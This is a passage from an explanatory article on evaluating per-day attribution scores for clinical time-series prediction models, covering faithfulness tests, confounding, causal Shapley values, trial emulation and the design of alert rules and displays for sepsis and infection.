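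TimeSHAP used the same rule as each test and still did poorly, so sharing a rule doesn't guarantee success. But a comparison is more convincing when the winning method doesn't share the test's rule. Some tests can't provide this kind of evidence. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that checking whether the scores add up to the prediction is trivial for a method that guarantees they will.

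### Contributions that cancel

Another weakness of common deletion tests, identified in *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), is that opposite contributions cancel out. Suppose four days contribute +20, −20, +5 and +4 points to a prediction. Deleting the first two together doesn't change the prediction, so a method that correctly ranks them highest gets no credit, while a method that ranks the last two highest gets credit for a change of 9 points.

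Their solution is to delete the inputs one at a time and add up the size of every change. The cumulative prediction difference is

$$\text{CPD} = |p_0 - p_1| + |p_1 - p_2| + \dots + |p_{K-1} - p_K|$$

Here $K$ is the number of inputs deleted, $p_k$ is the model's list of outcome probabilities without the $k$ highest-scoring inputs, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute changes across all outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, a 20-percentage-point change counts as 0.40, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" each change by 0.20. The better ranking now gets 0.80 and the worse one 0.18. The second measure, cumulative prediction preservation, uses the same calculation but removes the lowest-scoring inputs first, so a small total is better.

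Jang and colleagues also modified integrated gradients. The ordinary method moves every cell from zero to its real value together, which produces unrealistic records along the way. TIMING keeps random segments of the record at their real values while the other cells move. Its score for variable $d$ at time $t$ is

$$x_{t,d}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha\,M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

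The mask $M$ has a 1 for each cell that moves and a 0 for each cell that stays. The formula averages over random masks in which the scored cell moves. The scores no longer have to add up to the difference between two predictions, so a day's total is not a share of the predicted risk.

The methods were compared on a GRU that predicts death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. ExtremalMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods that learn masks.

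| Method | Cumulative difference, 50 cells | Comprehensiveness × 100, 20% masked at once |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.1 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.204 | 23.4 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | −0.9 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.7 |

Plain integrated gradients, a method from 2017, beats several newer methods on the cumulative measure, while ExtremalMask and ContraLSP lead on the older one. Keeping the signs of the scores when ranking them can by itself make a large difference. When the researchers ranked the integrated gradients by absolute size and masked the top 10 per cent, 97.4 per cent of the model's classifications stayed the same, compared with 85.5 per cent when they ranked the same scores with their signs.

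The new measure has its own bias, though the case against the older test is strong. It counts any change in the prediction in a method's favour, including changes caused by unrealistic records, and the researchers warn that deliberately alternating positive and negative inputs can inflate it. TIMING's lead over integrated gradients is also small, at 7 per cent when zeros replaced the deleted values, as in the method itself, and 3 per cent when averages did.

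A test with planted signals gave yet another ranking. On one artificial dataset, ContraLSP recovered much more of the planted signal than TIMING (0.851 against 0.434 on a measure of recall) but had a lower cumulative difference. Jang and colleagues argue that the model may not have used the planted cells. That is possible, but the result could also reflect a weakness in their measure.

Even when the analyst deletes whole days one at a time, positive and negative contributions within a day still cancel. A day with contributions of +8 and −7 points has an absolute score of 15, but deleting it changes the prediction by only 1 point. To test the absolute score, the analyst has to delete each day's variables separately.

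### Agreement with clinical severity

Plausibility must be tested separately from faithfulness. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) attributes the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to a reader and faithfulness as how well it reflects the model's reasoning. A faithful score may highlight something clinically absurd because the model uses it.

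Yeo and colleagues measured plausibility by checking whether high scores fell on values that indicate organ failure according to SOFA, a standard severity score, using AUROC (0.5 is chance). On the pretrained transformer, WinIT had the best plausibility, at 0.611, but its faithfulness was 0.030, well below TI-SAE's 0.076. Conversely, when the first transformer predicted long stays in MIMIC-IV, TI-SAE's faithfulness was among the best, but its plausibility was only 0.312. It mostly highlighted values that were not severe, which could be reasonable if the model used normal values to predict short stays.

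Four experienced clinicians also rated 30 of the labels that a language model had written for TI-SAE's patterns, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, though their agreement on individual labels was only fair. A language model then wrote explanations for 50 patients, based on either TI-SAE or integrated gradients. Most of the clinicians preferred TI-SAE's description of the clinical concepts in 39 cases and that of integrated gradients in 4. On faithfulness to the underlying analysis, most preferred TI-SAE in 4 cases and integrated gradients in 4, and called the other 42 a tie.

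Much of TI-SAE's advantage came from the labels. A language model acting as judge preferred its explanations by 33 to 15 on clinical concepts when the labels were included, but the result was 24 to 23 without them. A good label can make an explanation much easier to understand without making the choice of hours any more faithful to the model.

### When methods disagree about a day

Turbé and colleagues applied four scoring methods to one transformer that detects right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from an ECG. The methods highlighted clearly different parts of the same recording. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), another ECG study, notes that when methods disagree about the same model and recordings, they cannot all describe the model equally well.

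In the deletion tests of Turbé and colleagues, where higher is better, Shapley sampling reached 0.619 for the ECG transformer, integrated gradients 0.581 and KernelSHAP only 0.150, slightly below random scores at 0.156. A different method did best for a convolutional network on the same data, so the analyst has to test the methods on the hospital's own model. KernelSHAP may have done badly partly because an ECG has a huge number of possible combinations, which is less of a problem with 14 days. Turbé and colleagues also found that the scores ranked time steps better than they measured their relative effects, so "day 3 accounts for 40 per cent of the risk" needs more support than "day 3 ranks first".

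If two methods name different days, the analyst should first check that they explain the same prediction, use comparable references and treat signs the same way. The analyst should then replace each disputed day alone, and then both together, under at least two removal rules. Suppose one method picks day 2 and the other picks day 5. If replacing either alone lowers the predicted risk from 50 to 48 per cent, but replacing both lowers it to 20, the days probably carry the same information, and the report should name both. If replacing day 2 changes the prediction a lot under each rule and replacing day 5 does not, the evidence favours day 2.

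*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations differently, so the test should be chosen before the results are seen. If the tests don't settle which explanation is more faithful, reporting the disagreement is better than averaging the two sets of scores. Suppose one method gives days 2, 4 and 5 scores of 10, 8 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 8 and 10. The average puts day 4 first, although neither method ranked it highest.

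## Why a day that matters to the model may not be a day to act

A score can pass every test of faithfulness and still be a poor guide to action. Suppose day 3 has the highest score in a model that predicts death in intensive care, and a hospital therefore asks its staff to be especially alert on day 3. That decision rests on five premises:

1. The score is faithful, so the model really does use the data from day 3.
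2. Those data reflect the patient's condition.
3. That condition helps to cause the outcome.
4. Staff can still change it on day 3.
5. Changing it then does more good than harm.

Deletion tests and planted signals address only the first premise. The other premises are about the patient, the staff and the treatment, so experiments on the model alone cannot settle them.

### What the timing of a test reveals

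A hospital record shows what staff did as well as how the patient was. Informative observation means that whether and when staff measure something is itself information about the patient.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the predictive value of laboratory test results and test timing for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one test per patient at random and used it to predict whether the patient would be alive about three years later. Some models used the test's result, while others used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. All the models accounted for age, sex and race.

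Having had the test at all was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were less likely to survive for 211 of these and more likely for 22, such as cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction, and the timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them (68 per cent).

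White blood cell counts show how this happens. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4 per cent survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 p.m., at 93.0 per cent for low counts and 91.4 per cent for high ones. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test was a stronger sign of risk than an abnormal result.

The study included both inpatients and outpatients, and the hour of a test partly shows which group a patient was in. Adjusting for this weakened the association but did not remove it. Timing might still matter less among patients who are all in intensive care.

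*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) reports on models that predict whether sepsis will begin within 12 hours in intensive care patients. On patients outside the training data, a model given only the hour of the stay had an AUROC of 0.728. Adding how often staff had measured each variable in the last six hours raised it to 0.761, and then adding the measured values raised it only to 0.779. Those values came from the current hour alone, so a model with a better summary of earlier results might improve more. Still, a high day score from a model like this could largely reflect how long the patient had been in intensive care and how closely staff were monitoring them.

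Patterns caused by the hospital's schedule can look biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients. A peak in the day scores could have a similar cause.

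### Do sepsis models detect what doctors already suspect?

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict outcomes from what staff do. They trained networks on the first-day charges of 42.9 million American hospital admissions. The charges list tests, drugs and procedures but contain no results or vital signs. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the networks of Rajkomar and colleagues, which used full records. For long stays it was 0.82, compared with 0.86. The comparison is rough because the patients and hospitals differed, but a list of what staff did is evidently enough to predict both outcomes fairly well.

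For sepsis, it matters whether a model can warn doctors before they suspect it themselves. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals use. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

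| Predictions included | Epic model | Comparison model without doctors' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the Epic model's AUROC is slightly worse than chance. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise the predicted risk because doctors had already started treatment. The comparison model used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and its AUROC fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Some of the drop therefore comes from having to predict earlier with less data. The scoring method may also contribute, because the researchers scored each stay by its highest prediction, and an early cut-off leaves fewer predictions to choose from.

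The updated Epic model gave very different results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, another evaluation, reports little or no loss from stopping at the first blood culture or antibiotic order. Under one definition of sepsis, though, stopping at the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75.

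So not all sepsis models depend on doctors' suspicions, and each model needs its own test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) add, in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, that the fall in AUROC does not measure how much a model depends on clinical judgement, because the cut-off also changes which patients and predictions are included. An order may be part of routine screening, or a doctor may write it hours after becoming worried.

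Yang and colleagues also distinguish this problem from leakage, in which a model receives data from after the prediction time. A model making a prediction at 10 a.m. can legitimately use an antibiotic order from 9 a.m., but if it relies on that order, it can't be expected to work at 8 a.m., before anyone was worried.

### Separating an order from its result

Suppose a doctor finds a patient confused and grey on the morning of day 3, orders a lactate test and a blood culture, and starts an antibiotic. The lactate turns out to be normal. Nobody enters the doctor's impression in the table. A researcher gives the model three versions of day 3:

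| Version of day 3 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Complete | 28% |
| Orders and treatment kept, results hidden | 30% |
| Orders, treatment and results all removed | 11% |

Day 3 adds 17 points to the predicted risk. The orders and the antibiotic add 19, and the results subtract 2. A reader of the timeline would probably assume the tests had found something alarming. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn about cases like this, in which a doctor rules out a disease after a normal result but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered.

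A researcher can run the same check on a whole cohort by removing every test result, keeping the names and times of the tests, and computing the predictions and day scores again. If day 3 still stands out, its high score may mostly reflect staff becoming concerned that day.

However, a model trained only on complete records may predict poorly from records without values. *MILM* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to predict death and long stays from the first 24 hours of intensive care. One version was trained on records without values and then on complete ones, and another only on complete ones. With the values hidden in the MIMIC-IV data, the version trained only on complete records did no better than the original language model, which had no medical training, while the other version did clearly better. A bad result from an existing model therefore doesn't prove that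 the times are uninformative. Training a separate model on the times alone shows how much information they carry, and testing the existing model shows how much of that information it can use on its own.

Chung and colleagues also studied tests whose results had not arrived by the prediction time. Marking these tests as pending in the input to their two-stage model, rather than leaving them out, raised the AUROC for death from 0.795 to 0.803 but lowered it for long stays from 0.776 to 0.771. The small gain for death came entirely from the information that someone had taken a sample or begun a note.

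Filling the gaps with estimated values doesn't necessarily remove this information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills them with a separate network, and acknowledges that the pattern of measurements remains partly accessible. Dividing orders from results also doesn't perfectly separate the staff's decisions from the patient's condition. A worried nurse may take an extra blood pressure reading, which then counts as a result.

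### A treatment that looks dangerous

Even if day 3's data describe the patient accurately, they may predict the outcome without causing it. Confounding arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. In this invented group of 200 patients, half are severely ill, and doctors treat most of the severe patients on day 3 but few of the mild ones:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Mortality |
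|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All treated | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| All untreated | 100 | 18 | 18% |

Treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated ones only because 80 of the 100 treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20 in the untreated group. Among both the severe and the mild patients, mortality is lower with treatment.

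Estimating the treatment's effect requires applying each mortality rate to the same mix of patients. If only severity influenced the doctors' choice, treating everyone would lead to 40 deaths among the severe patients and 5 among the mild, a mortality of 22.5 per cent. Treating nobody would lead to 50 and 10 deaths, or 30 per cent. The treatment therefore lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points on average.

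Suppose a model's input includes the treatment but not the severity. The model predicts a 33 per cent risk of death for treated patients and 18 per cent for the others. With the average of 25.5 per cent as the baseline, day 3, which contains the treatment entry, scores +7.5 percentage points for every treated patient. The score is faithful to the model, because the treatment entry raises the prediction by that much. But a clinician who took the score as advice would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

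This worry is realistic for the Fuenlabrada models because their daily tables include antibiotics and ventilation but not the fevers or blood tests that may have prompted those treatments.

### Treatment over several days

Confounding is harder to remove when treatment continues over several days. Suppose doctors give a drug on day 2 to patients with low blood pressure. The drug affects blood pressure on day 3, which the doctors use to decide whether to continue. A patient's changing condition then influences both later treatment and the outcome. This is called time-varying confounding.

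Blood pressure on day 3 is both a reason for treatment on day 3 and a result of treatment on day 2. If researchers ignore this blood pressure, the drug looks harmful on day 3, because the patients who still need the drug are sicker. If they compare only patients with the same blood pressure on day 3, they hide the benefit of the day-2 dose, which helped by raising blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model that includes every day's treatment and blood pressure hides this benefit in the same way.

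Early causes can lose their scores in the same way. In another invented group of 200 patients, 100 miss a preventive antibiotic on day 1. Thirty of them have an infection by day 3, compared with 10 of the other 100. Half the infected patients die, as do 5 per cent of the rest.

| Preventive dose on day 1 | Infected by day 3 | Expected deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 30 | 18.5 |
| Given | 10 | 9.5 |

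If nothing else differs between the groups, giving the dose prevents nine deaths per 100 patients. But once the model has data on who is infected on day 3, the missed dose adds nothing to the prediction. A model can predict a 50 per cent risk of death for infected patients and 5 per cent for the others without using day 1. Day 3 then gets the whole score, although the best chance to act was on day 1.

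A low score can also mislead, because staff may still need to act on that day. Suppose a certain sign on day 2 leads to immediate surgery, which saves nearly every patient with the sign. These patients rarely die in the training data, so day 2 gets a low score. Staff who watched patients less closely on day 2 because of the low score would be cutting back the care that produced it.

### Whether acting is possible and worthwhile

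A patient's day 3 can be scored only after that day's data have been recorded, so staff who want to act on day 3 have to assume that it will matter for the next patient too. They may also be unable to change what the model relies on. In the heatmaps from Fuenlabrada, for example, the number of other patients with resistant germs scored high, and a doctor treating one patient can hardly reduce that number the same day.

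With sepsis, a daily score may come too late. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, half of the patients who developed sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, well before a 24-hour time slot would have ended. Doctors may want to act even sooner. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under a common definition. A model trained to predict that onset could be accurate and still warn doctors after the best time for treatment.

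Even a timely action can do harm. Wong and colleagues found that, at a threshold where the updated Epic model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. If doctors gave antibiotics to all the flagged patients, most would risk side effects without having sepsis, and wider use of antibiotics would encourage resistance.

The balance of benefit and harm can also differ between patients. The treatment in the 200-patient example prevents 10 deaths per 100 severe patients but only 5 per 100 mild ones. If it also caused lasting kidney damage in 8 of every 100 patients, the case for treating mild patients would be much weaker. The day score contains none of this information, because the model predicts only death and does not account for kidney damage or how much it matters.

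### Changing the record and changing the patient

Changing a model's input, as Hill and colleagues did when they moved events within a record, can have a different effect from changing a patient's care. For the 200 patients, changing a treated patient's entry from "treated" to "untreated" lowers the prediction of the model that omits severity from 33 to 18 per cent. If doctors had actually withheld the treatment, the risk would have risen from 40 to 50 per cent for a severe patient, or from 5 to 10 per cent for a mild one.

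The two kinds of intervention can give the same result. A model that has severity as an input predicts a risk of 40 per cent for a severe patient with treatment and 50 per cent without, and those are also the real risks. This happens only if the inputs include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and nothing that the treatment later changed. A table with every day of the stay almost always fails the second condition, because the data for day 4 include the effects of what staff did on day 3.

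### Shapley values with a causal order

Two variants of the Shapley value are designed to account for which inputs cause which. Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which reveal the inputs only in orders that put causes before their effects. As a result, inputs with interchangeable roles can get different scores, which the standard Shapley value doesn't allow. Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which keep all the orders but fill in the unknown inputs differently. They treat each known input as if somebody had set it, so it can change the values filled in for its effects but not for its causes.

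The next table shows the scores these methods give for a treated patient with severe illness. The model's inputs are severity on day 1 and treatment on day 3. The prediction is 40 per cent and the baseline is 25.5 per cent, so each pair of scores adds up to 14.5 percentage points.

| Shapley value | How it fills in an unknown input | Day 1, severity | Day 3, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | From all patients | +18.5 | −4 |
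| Conditional | From patients with the same known input | +11.75 | +2.75 |
| Asymmetric | Like conditional, but always reveals severity first | +16.5 | −2 |
| Causal | Severity affects treatment but not the reverse | +17 | −2.5 |

The conditional version gives the treatment a positive score because learning that a patient was treated suggests that the patient is severely ill. The asymmetric version prevents this by revealing the severity first, which raises the expected prediction from 25.5 to 42 per cent, the average for severe patients. Revealing the treatment then lowers it to 40 per cent.

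Both causal variants correct the sign here, but so does the marginal version. None of the scores equals the treatment's effect, which is −10 points for this patient. The asymmetric score is only −2 because 80 per cent of severe patients already get the treatment, so the average risk among all severe patients, 42 per cent, already includes most of its benefit. If doctors treated every severe patient, the score would be zero, no matter how many lives the treatment saved.

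The variants are more useful for early causes. For an infected patient who missed the preventive dose, the marginal version scores day 1 at zero. The asymmetric version reveals day 1 first, which raises the expected risk from 14 to 18.5 per cent, so day 1 scores +4.5 and day 3 scores +31.5. The day-1 score is half of the dose's real effect of 9 points because half of the patients in the baseline also missed the dose.

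When each player is a whole day, the causal order is known, because day 3 can't affect day 1. The days can then be added in only one order, so each day's asymmetric score is the change in the expected prediction when its data are added to those of earlier days. The order of events within a day may still be unclear. If an antibiotic and a high lactate are recorded on the same day, the researcher has to know which came first to order them correctly.

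Both variants also need a good model of how the later data depend on the earlier data, and neither can correct for an unrecorded common cause. If the treatment is the model's only input, all four methods give it +7.5 points, because no other input can receive part of the score. That score is as misleading as before, though the method's name may make it sound more trustworthy. When their assumptions hold, these methods divide the model's prediction in a way that follows the causal order, but they don't estimate what would happen if a doctor acted differently.

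### Asking about an action

To find out whether acting on day 3 helps, researchers have to specify the action. "More vigilance on day 3" is too vague to study. They could instead ask whether, among patients who are in the unit at 8 a.m. on day 3 with a new fever and no antibiotic, starting an antibiotic within six hours reduces deaths over the next 28 days compared with waiting for the culture result.

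Researchers can try to answer this from existing records by emulating a trial. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and which outcomes they would measure. Then they look for patients in the records who match the plan.

*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* warns of immortal time bias, which arises when follow-up begins before the treatment does. Suppose 100 patients arrive and 20 die before day 3. On day 3, doctors give 40 of the remaining 80 a treatment that has no effect, and 10 patients in each group of 40 later die. If follow-up starts at admission, mortality is 25 per cent among the treated and 50 per cent among the other 60. The treatment seems to halve the risk only because patients had to survive until day 3 to get it. If follow-up starts on day 3, mortality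 is 25 per cent in both groups.

The six hours allowed for starting the antibiotic create a smaller version of this problem. A patient who dies at 10 a.m. without an antibiotic has followed both plans so far. A common solution is to enter each patient twice, once under each plan, and stop following a copy when the patient's care no longer matches that copy's plan. The analysis then gives more weight to similar copies that remain.

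The choice of patients can also introduce bias. The same guide gives the example of comparing albumin with crystalloids, two kinds of intravenous fluid, in patients whose bills carry a code for sepsis. Albumin costs more, so patients who get it are more likely to have the code, while patients on crystalloids have it only if they are very ill. Albumin therefore looks better than it is. Selecting patients by their condition at 8 a.m. avoids this bias.

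### Estimating the effect from records

The g-methods are a family of statistical methods for estimating the effects of treatments that change over time. One of them, the g-formula, extends the calculation for the 200 patients to several days. For treatment $a_1$ on day 1 and $a_2$ on day 2, the expected risk is

$$\sum_{l_1,\,l_2} P(\text{death}\mid l_1,a_1,l_2,a_2)\;P(l_2\mid l_1,a_1)\;P(l_1)$$

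Here $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the patient's condition on days 1 and 2, before each day's treatment. The formula starts with the mix of conditions on day 1, calculates how the first treatment would change the mix on day 2, and applies the risk of death for each combination. It can therefore adjust for blood pressure on the second day while still counting the first dose's effect on it.

Inverse probability weighting, another g-method, reaches the same goal by counting some patients more than once. In the example, 80 per cent of severe patients got the treatment, so each of them counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Among mild patients, 20 per cent got it, so each of them counts as 5. The 32 deaths among treated severe patients become 40, and the single death among treated mild patients becomes 5. The weighted total is 45 deaths in 200 patients, or 22.5 per cent again.

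The calculation also shows how much such estimates can depend on a few patients. One more death among the 20 treated mild patients would raise the estimate for treating everyone from 22.5 to 25 per cent. If no mild patient had been treated, the researchers would have no data on how such patients fare with treatment and could only guess.

The g-methods therefore need data on every relevant kind of patient under each treatment option. They also need a clearly defined treatment, sound statistical models and, above all, a record of everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. That last requirement is hard to assume for the confused, grey patient whose appearance nobody entered in the table. If doctors treated such patients more often and these patients also died more often, the treatment would look worse than it is even after adjustment. Informative observation matters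 too, because a missing lactate result may mean the doctor saw no reason to test.

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance determines who gets the treatment and when. The STARRT-AKI trial, published in 2020, studied when to start dialysis in about 3,000 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury. Doctors aimed to start within 12 hours of eligibility in one group, while in the other they waited until a clear need arose or the injury had lasted more than three days.

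After 90 days, 43.9 per cent of the early-dialysis group and 43.7 per cent of the other group had died. Among the survivors, 10.4 per cent of the early-dialysis group still needed dialysis, compared with 6.0 per cent of the other group. Adverse events were also more common with early dialysis. A model might well have given a high score to the day the kidneys began to fail, and that day might have predicted death very well, but starting dialysis sooner didn't save lives.

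About 38 per cent of the patients in the trial's waiting group never had dialysis. A study that used records to compare early starters with late starters would leave out everyone like them, including those whose kidneys recovered without it. To match the trial, the study would have to follow every patient from the day when it was still possible either to start dialysis or to wait.

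## Turning scores into flagged days and testing whether that helps

A flagged day is a patient-day that a stated rule selects for extra clinical attention. The rule can take several forms. A ward rule covers certain days of every stay, such as "check every patient for infection on days 2 and 3". The vigilance proposal from Fuenlabrada would probably lead to a rule of this kind. A patient alert notifies staff that one patient is at high risk today. A review pointer marks the past days in a patient's chart that a clinician should open first.

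Day scores suit the review pointer because they show which recorded data moved a prediction. For a ward rule, the hospital needs to know on which days the event is most likely. For an alert, it needs a reliable estimate of the patient's current risk.

### Choosing days for a whole ward

A ward rule should start from the hazard. If $n_t$ patients are in the unit without an infection at the start of day $t$, and $d_t$ of them acquire one that day, the hazard is $h_t = d_t/n_t$. Suppose a unit admits 1,000 patients:

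| Day | Patients at risk | New infections | Left or died without infection | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 190 | 1% |
| 2 | 800 | 16 | 184 | 2% |
| 3 | 600 | 18 | 182 | 3% |
| 4 | 400 | 16 | 134 | 4% |
| 5 | 250 | 15 | 85 | 6% |

Day 3 has the most infections, but the hazard is highest on day 5. If staff have time to examine 250 patients, they can examine everyone on day 5 and cover 15 infections. Examining 250 of the 600 patients on day 3 would cover only 7.5 on average.

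Discharge and death are competing events, because a patient who has left the unit or died can no longer acquire an infection there. The proportion of patients who acquire one by day 5 is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5} \frac{n_t}{n_1}\,h_t = \frac{75}{1{,}000} = 7.5\%$$

A researcher who ignored the departures and combined the daily hazards would get 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.94, or about 15 per cent, which would be the risk if nobody left the unit. If data collection ends while some patients are still in the unit, the researcher replaces $n_t/n_1$ with an estimated probability of remaining at risk. Counting deaths and discharges separately also helps, because a day with few new infections isn't safe if many patients died.

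A high hazard shows only where attention would meet the most cases per patient examined, not whether it would prevent them.

### Calibrating an alert

A patient alert needs a calibrated risk, which means that among patient-days with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, about 10 per cent are followed by the event. AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

Models that learn from rare events can be poorly calibrated. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, for example, gave extra weight to missed positives, which multiplies the predicted odds by roughly four. A patient with a true risk of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9, so the model would give odds of about 4 to 9, or a risk of 31 per cent. Dividing the odds by four approximately corrects this, but the hospital should still compare the corrected predictions with what happened to its own patients.

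### A comparison on 1,000 patient-days

Suppose a ward has 1,000 patient-days, and 40 events occur within the following 48 hours. For simplicity, each event belongs to only one patient-day. The ward compares two rules:

| Rule | Days flagged | Events caught | Flags per event caught | Events after unflagged days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 2 and 3 of every stay | 300 | 18 | 16.7 | 22 |
| Highest predicted risks | 150 | 20 | 7.5 | 20 |

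The risk rule catches two more events than the calendar rule with half the flags. Flagging 300 days at random would catch 12 events on average, so the calendar rule catches 1.5 times as many as chance. Flagging 150 days at random would catch six, so the risk rule catches more than three times as many as chance. If the ward could handle only 150 flags and chose them at random from days 2 and 3, it would catch about nine events.

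These numbers are invented, and the calendar rule might do better in a ward where nearly all events came at a fixed time after admission and the model predicted poorly. The rule also needs no software, and a nurse can remember it.

A day score is worth using only if it adds something to the risk rule. It is unlikely to improve the choice of flags much, because it comes from the same model and data as the predicted risk. The fair test of a rule that combines the two is whether it catches more than 20 events with 150 flags in patients whose data were not used to design it.

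The score could instead help staff after the alert, by directing them to the relevant part of the chart. A test of this use should compare the score with a simple alternative, such as opening the latest day first or highlighting abnormal results. Suppose reading the score takes one minute for each of the 150 flags and saves four minutes of searching in a third of them. Staff would spend 150 minutes reading scores and save 200 minutes of searching, a net gain of 20 seconds per flag. That gain would disappear if the score sometimes sent a doctor to the wrong day.

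A bigger worry is that staff may pay less attention on unflagged days. Under the calendar rule, 22 of the 40 events follow unflagged days. If extra attention prevents a third of the other 18 events, six patients benefit. But if reduced attention on the 700 unflagged patient-days increases the 22 events by 27 per cent, six more patients are harmed, cancelling the benefit. A flagging rule therefore needs a minimum standard of care for unflagged patients, as well as staff time for the extra work.

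### What the display should contain

For a review pointer, the display could look like this:

**The predicted risk of infection in the next 48 hours is 14 per cent.** The model calculated this at 8 a.m. on day 5 from data available by then. Of 100 earlier patient-days with a similar prediction, 13 were followed by an infection.

| Part of the record | Score, in percentage points | Range over five retrained models | Values | Missing or carried forward |
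|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 3 to 5 | Average patient | None |
| Admission facts | +2 | +1 to +3 | Age 78, emergency surgery | None |
| Day 1 | +1 | 0 to +2 | Catheter inserted | Lactate not measured |
| Day 2 | −1 | −2 to +1 | Temperature 36.9 °C | White cell count carried forward |
| Day 3 | +6 | +3 to +8 | Temperature 38.6 °C, white cell count up from 9 to 15 | None |
| Day 4 | +2 | −1 to +5 | Temperature 38.4 °C | White cell count carried forward |

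*The scores show how recorded data moved this prediction. They do not show what caused the patient's condition or whether a treatment would help.*

The scores are signed and add up to the predicted risk, so a reader can see that day 2 lowered it. The values matter at least as much as the scores, because a doctor can judge a temperature of 38.6 °C without trusting the model. The last column shows that the high white cell count on day 4 is the result from day 3. If the ranges overlap so much that different days rank first in different models, the display should name a longer period or leave out the ranking.

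This is a lot to read during a busy shift. The first screen could show only the risk, the prediction time, the highest-scoring day with its values, and the warning, with the full table available on request.

Existing timelines show why the values belong next to the scores. In *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (2020), Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues trained a network on 163,050 Danish hospital admissions to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. For sepsis, the AUROC was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier. Their timeline covers the last 24 hours and shows the ten highest-scoring variables as rows of dots, with larger dots for higher scores and colours for unusually high or low values.

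For one patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76.2 per cent, the dots for pulse and breathing rate grew larger towards the prediction time because the network gave more weight to recent measurements. The values did not seem to rise, but a doctor who looked only at the size of the dots might think the patient was getting worse. The researchers developed the model in discussion with emergency doctors, but left it to later work to compare how well this and other displays inform clinicians.

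### Score spikes during ambulance journeys

Agreement between score spikes and vital signs can look more convincing than it is. In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,519 journeys in which a London team moved critically ill children between hospitals. Their transformers use second-by-second vital signs from the last 15 minutes, with up to two hours of earlier averages, to predict whether a child's breathing or circulation will deteriorate in the next 15 minutes. The AUROC was 0.851 for respiratory deterioration and 0.792 for cardiovascular.

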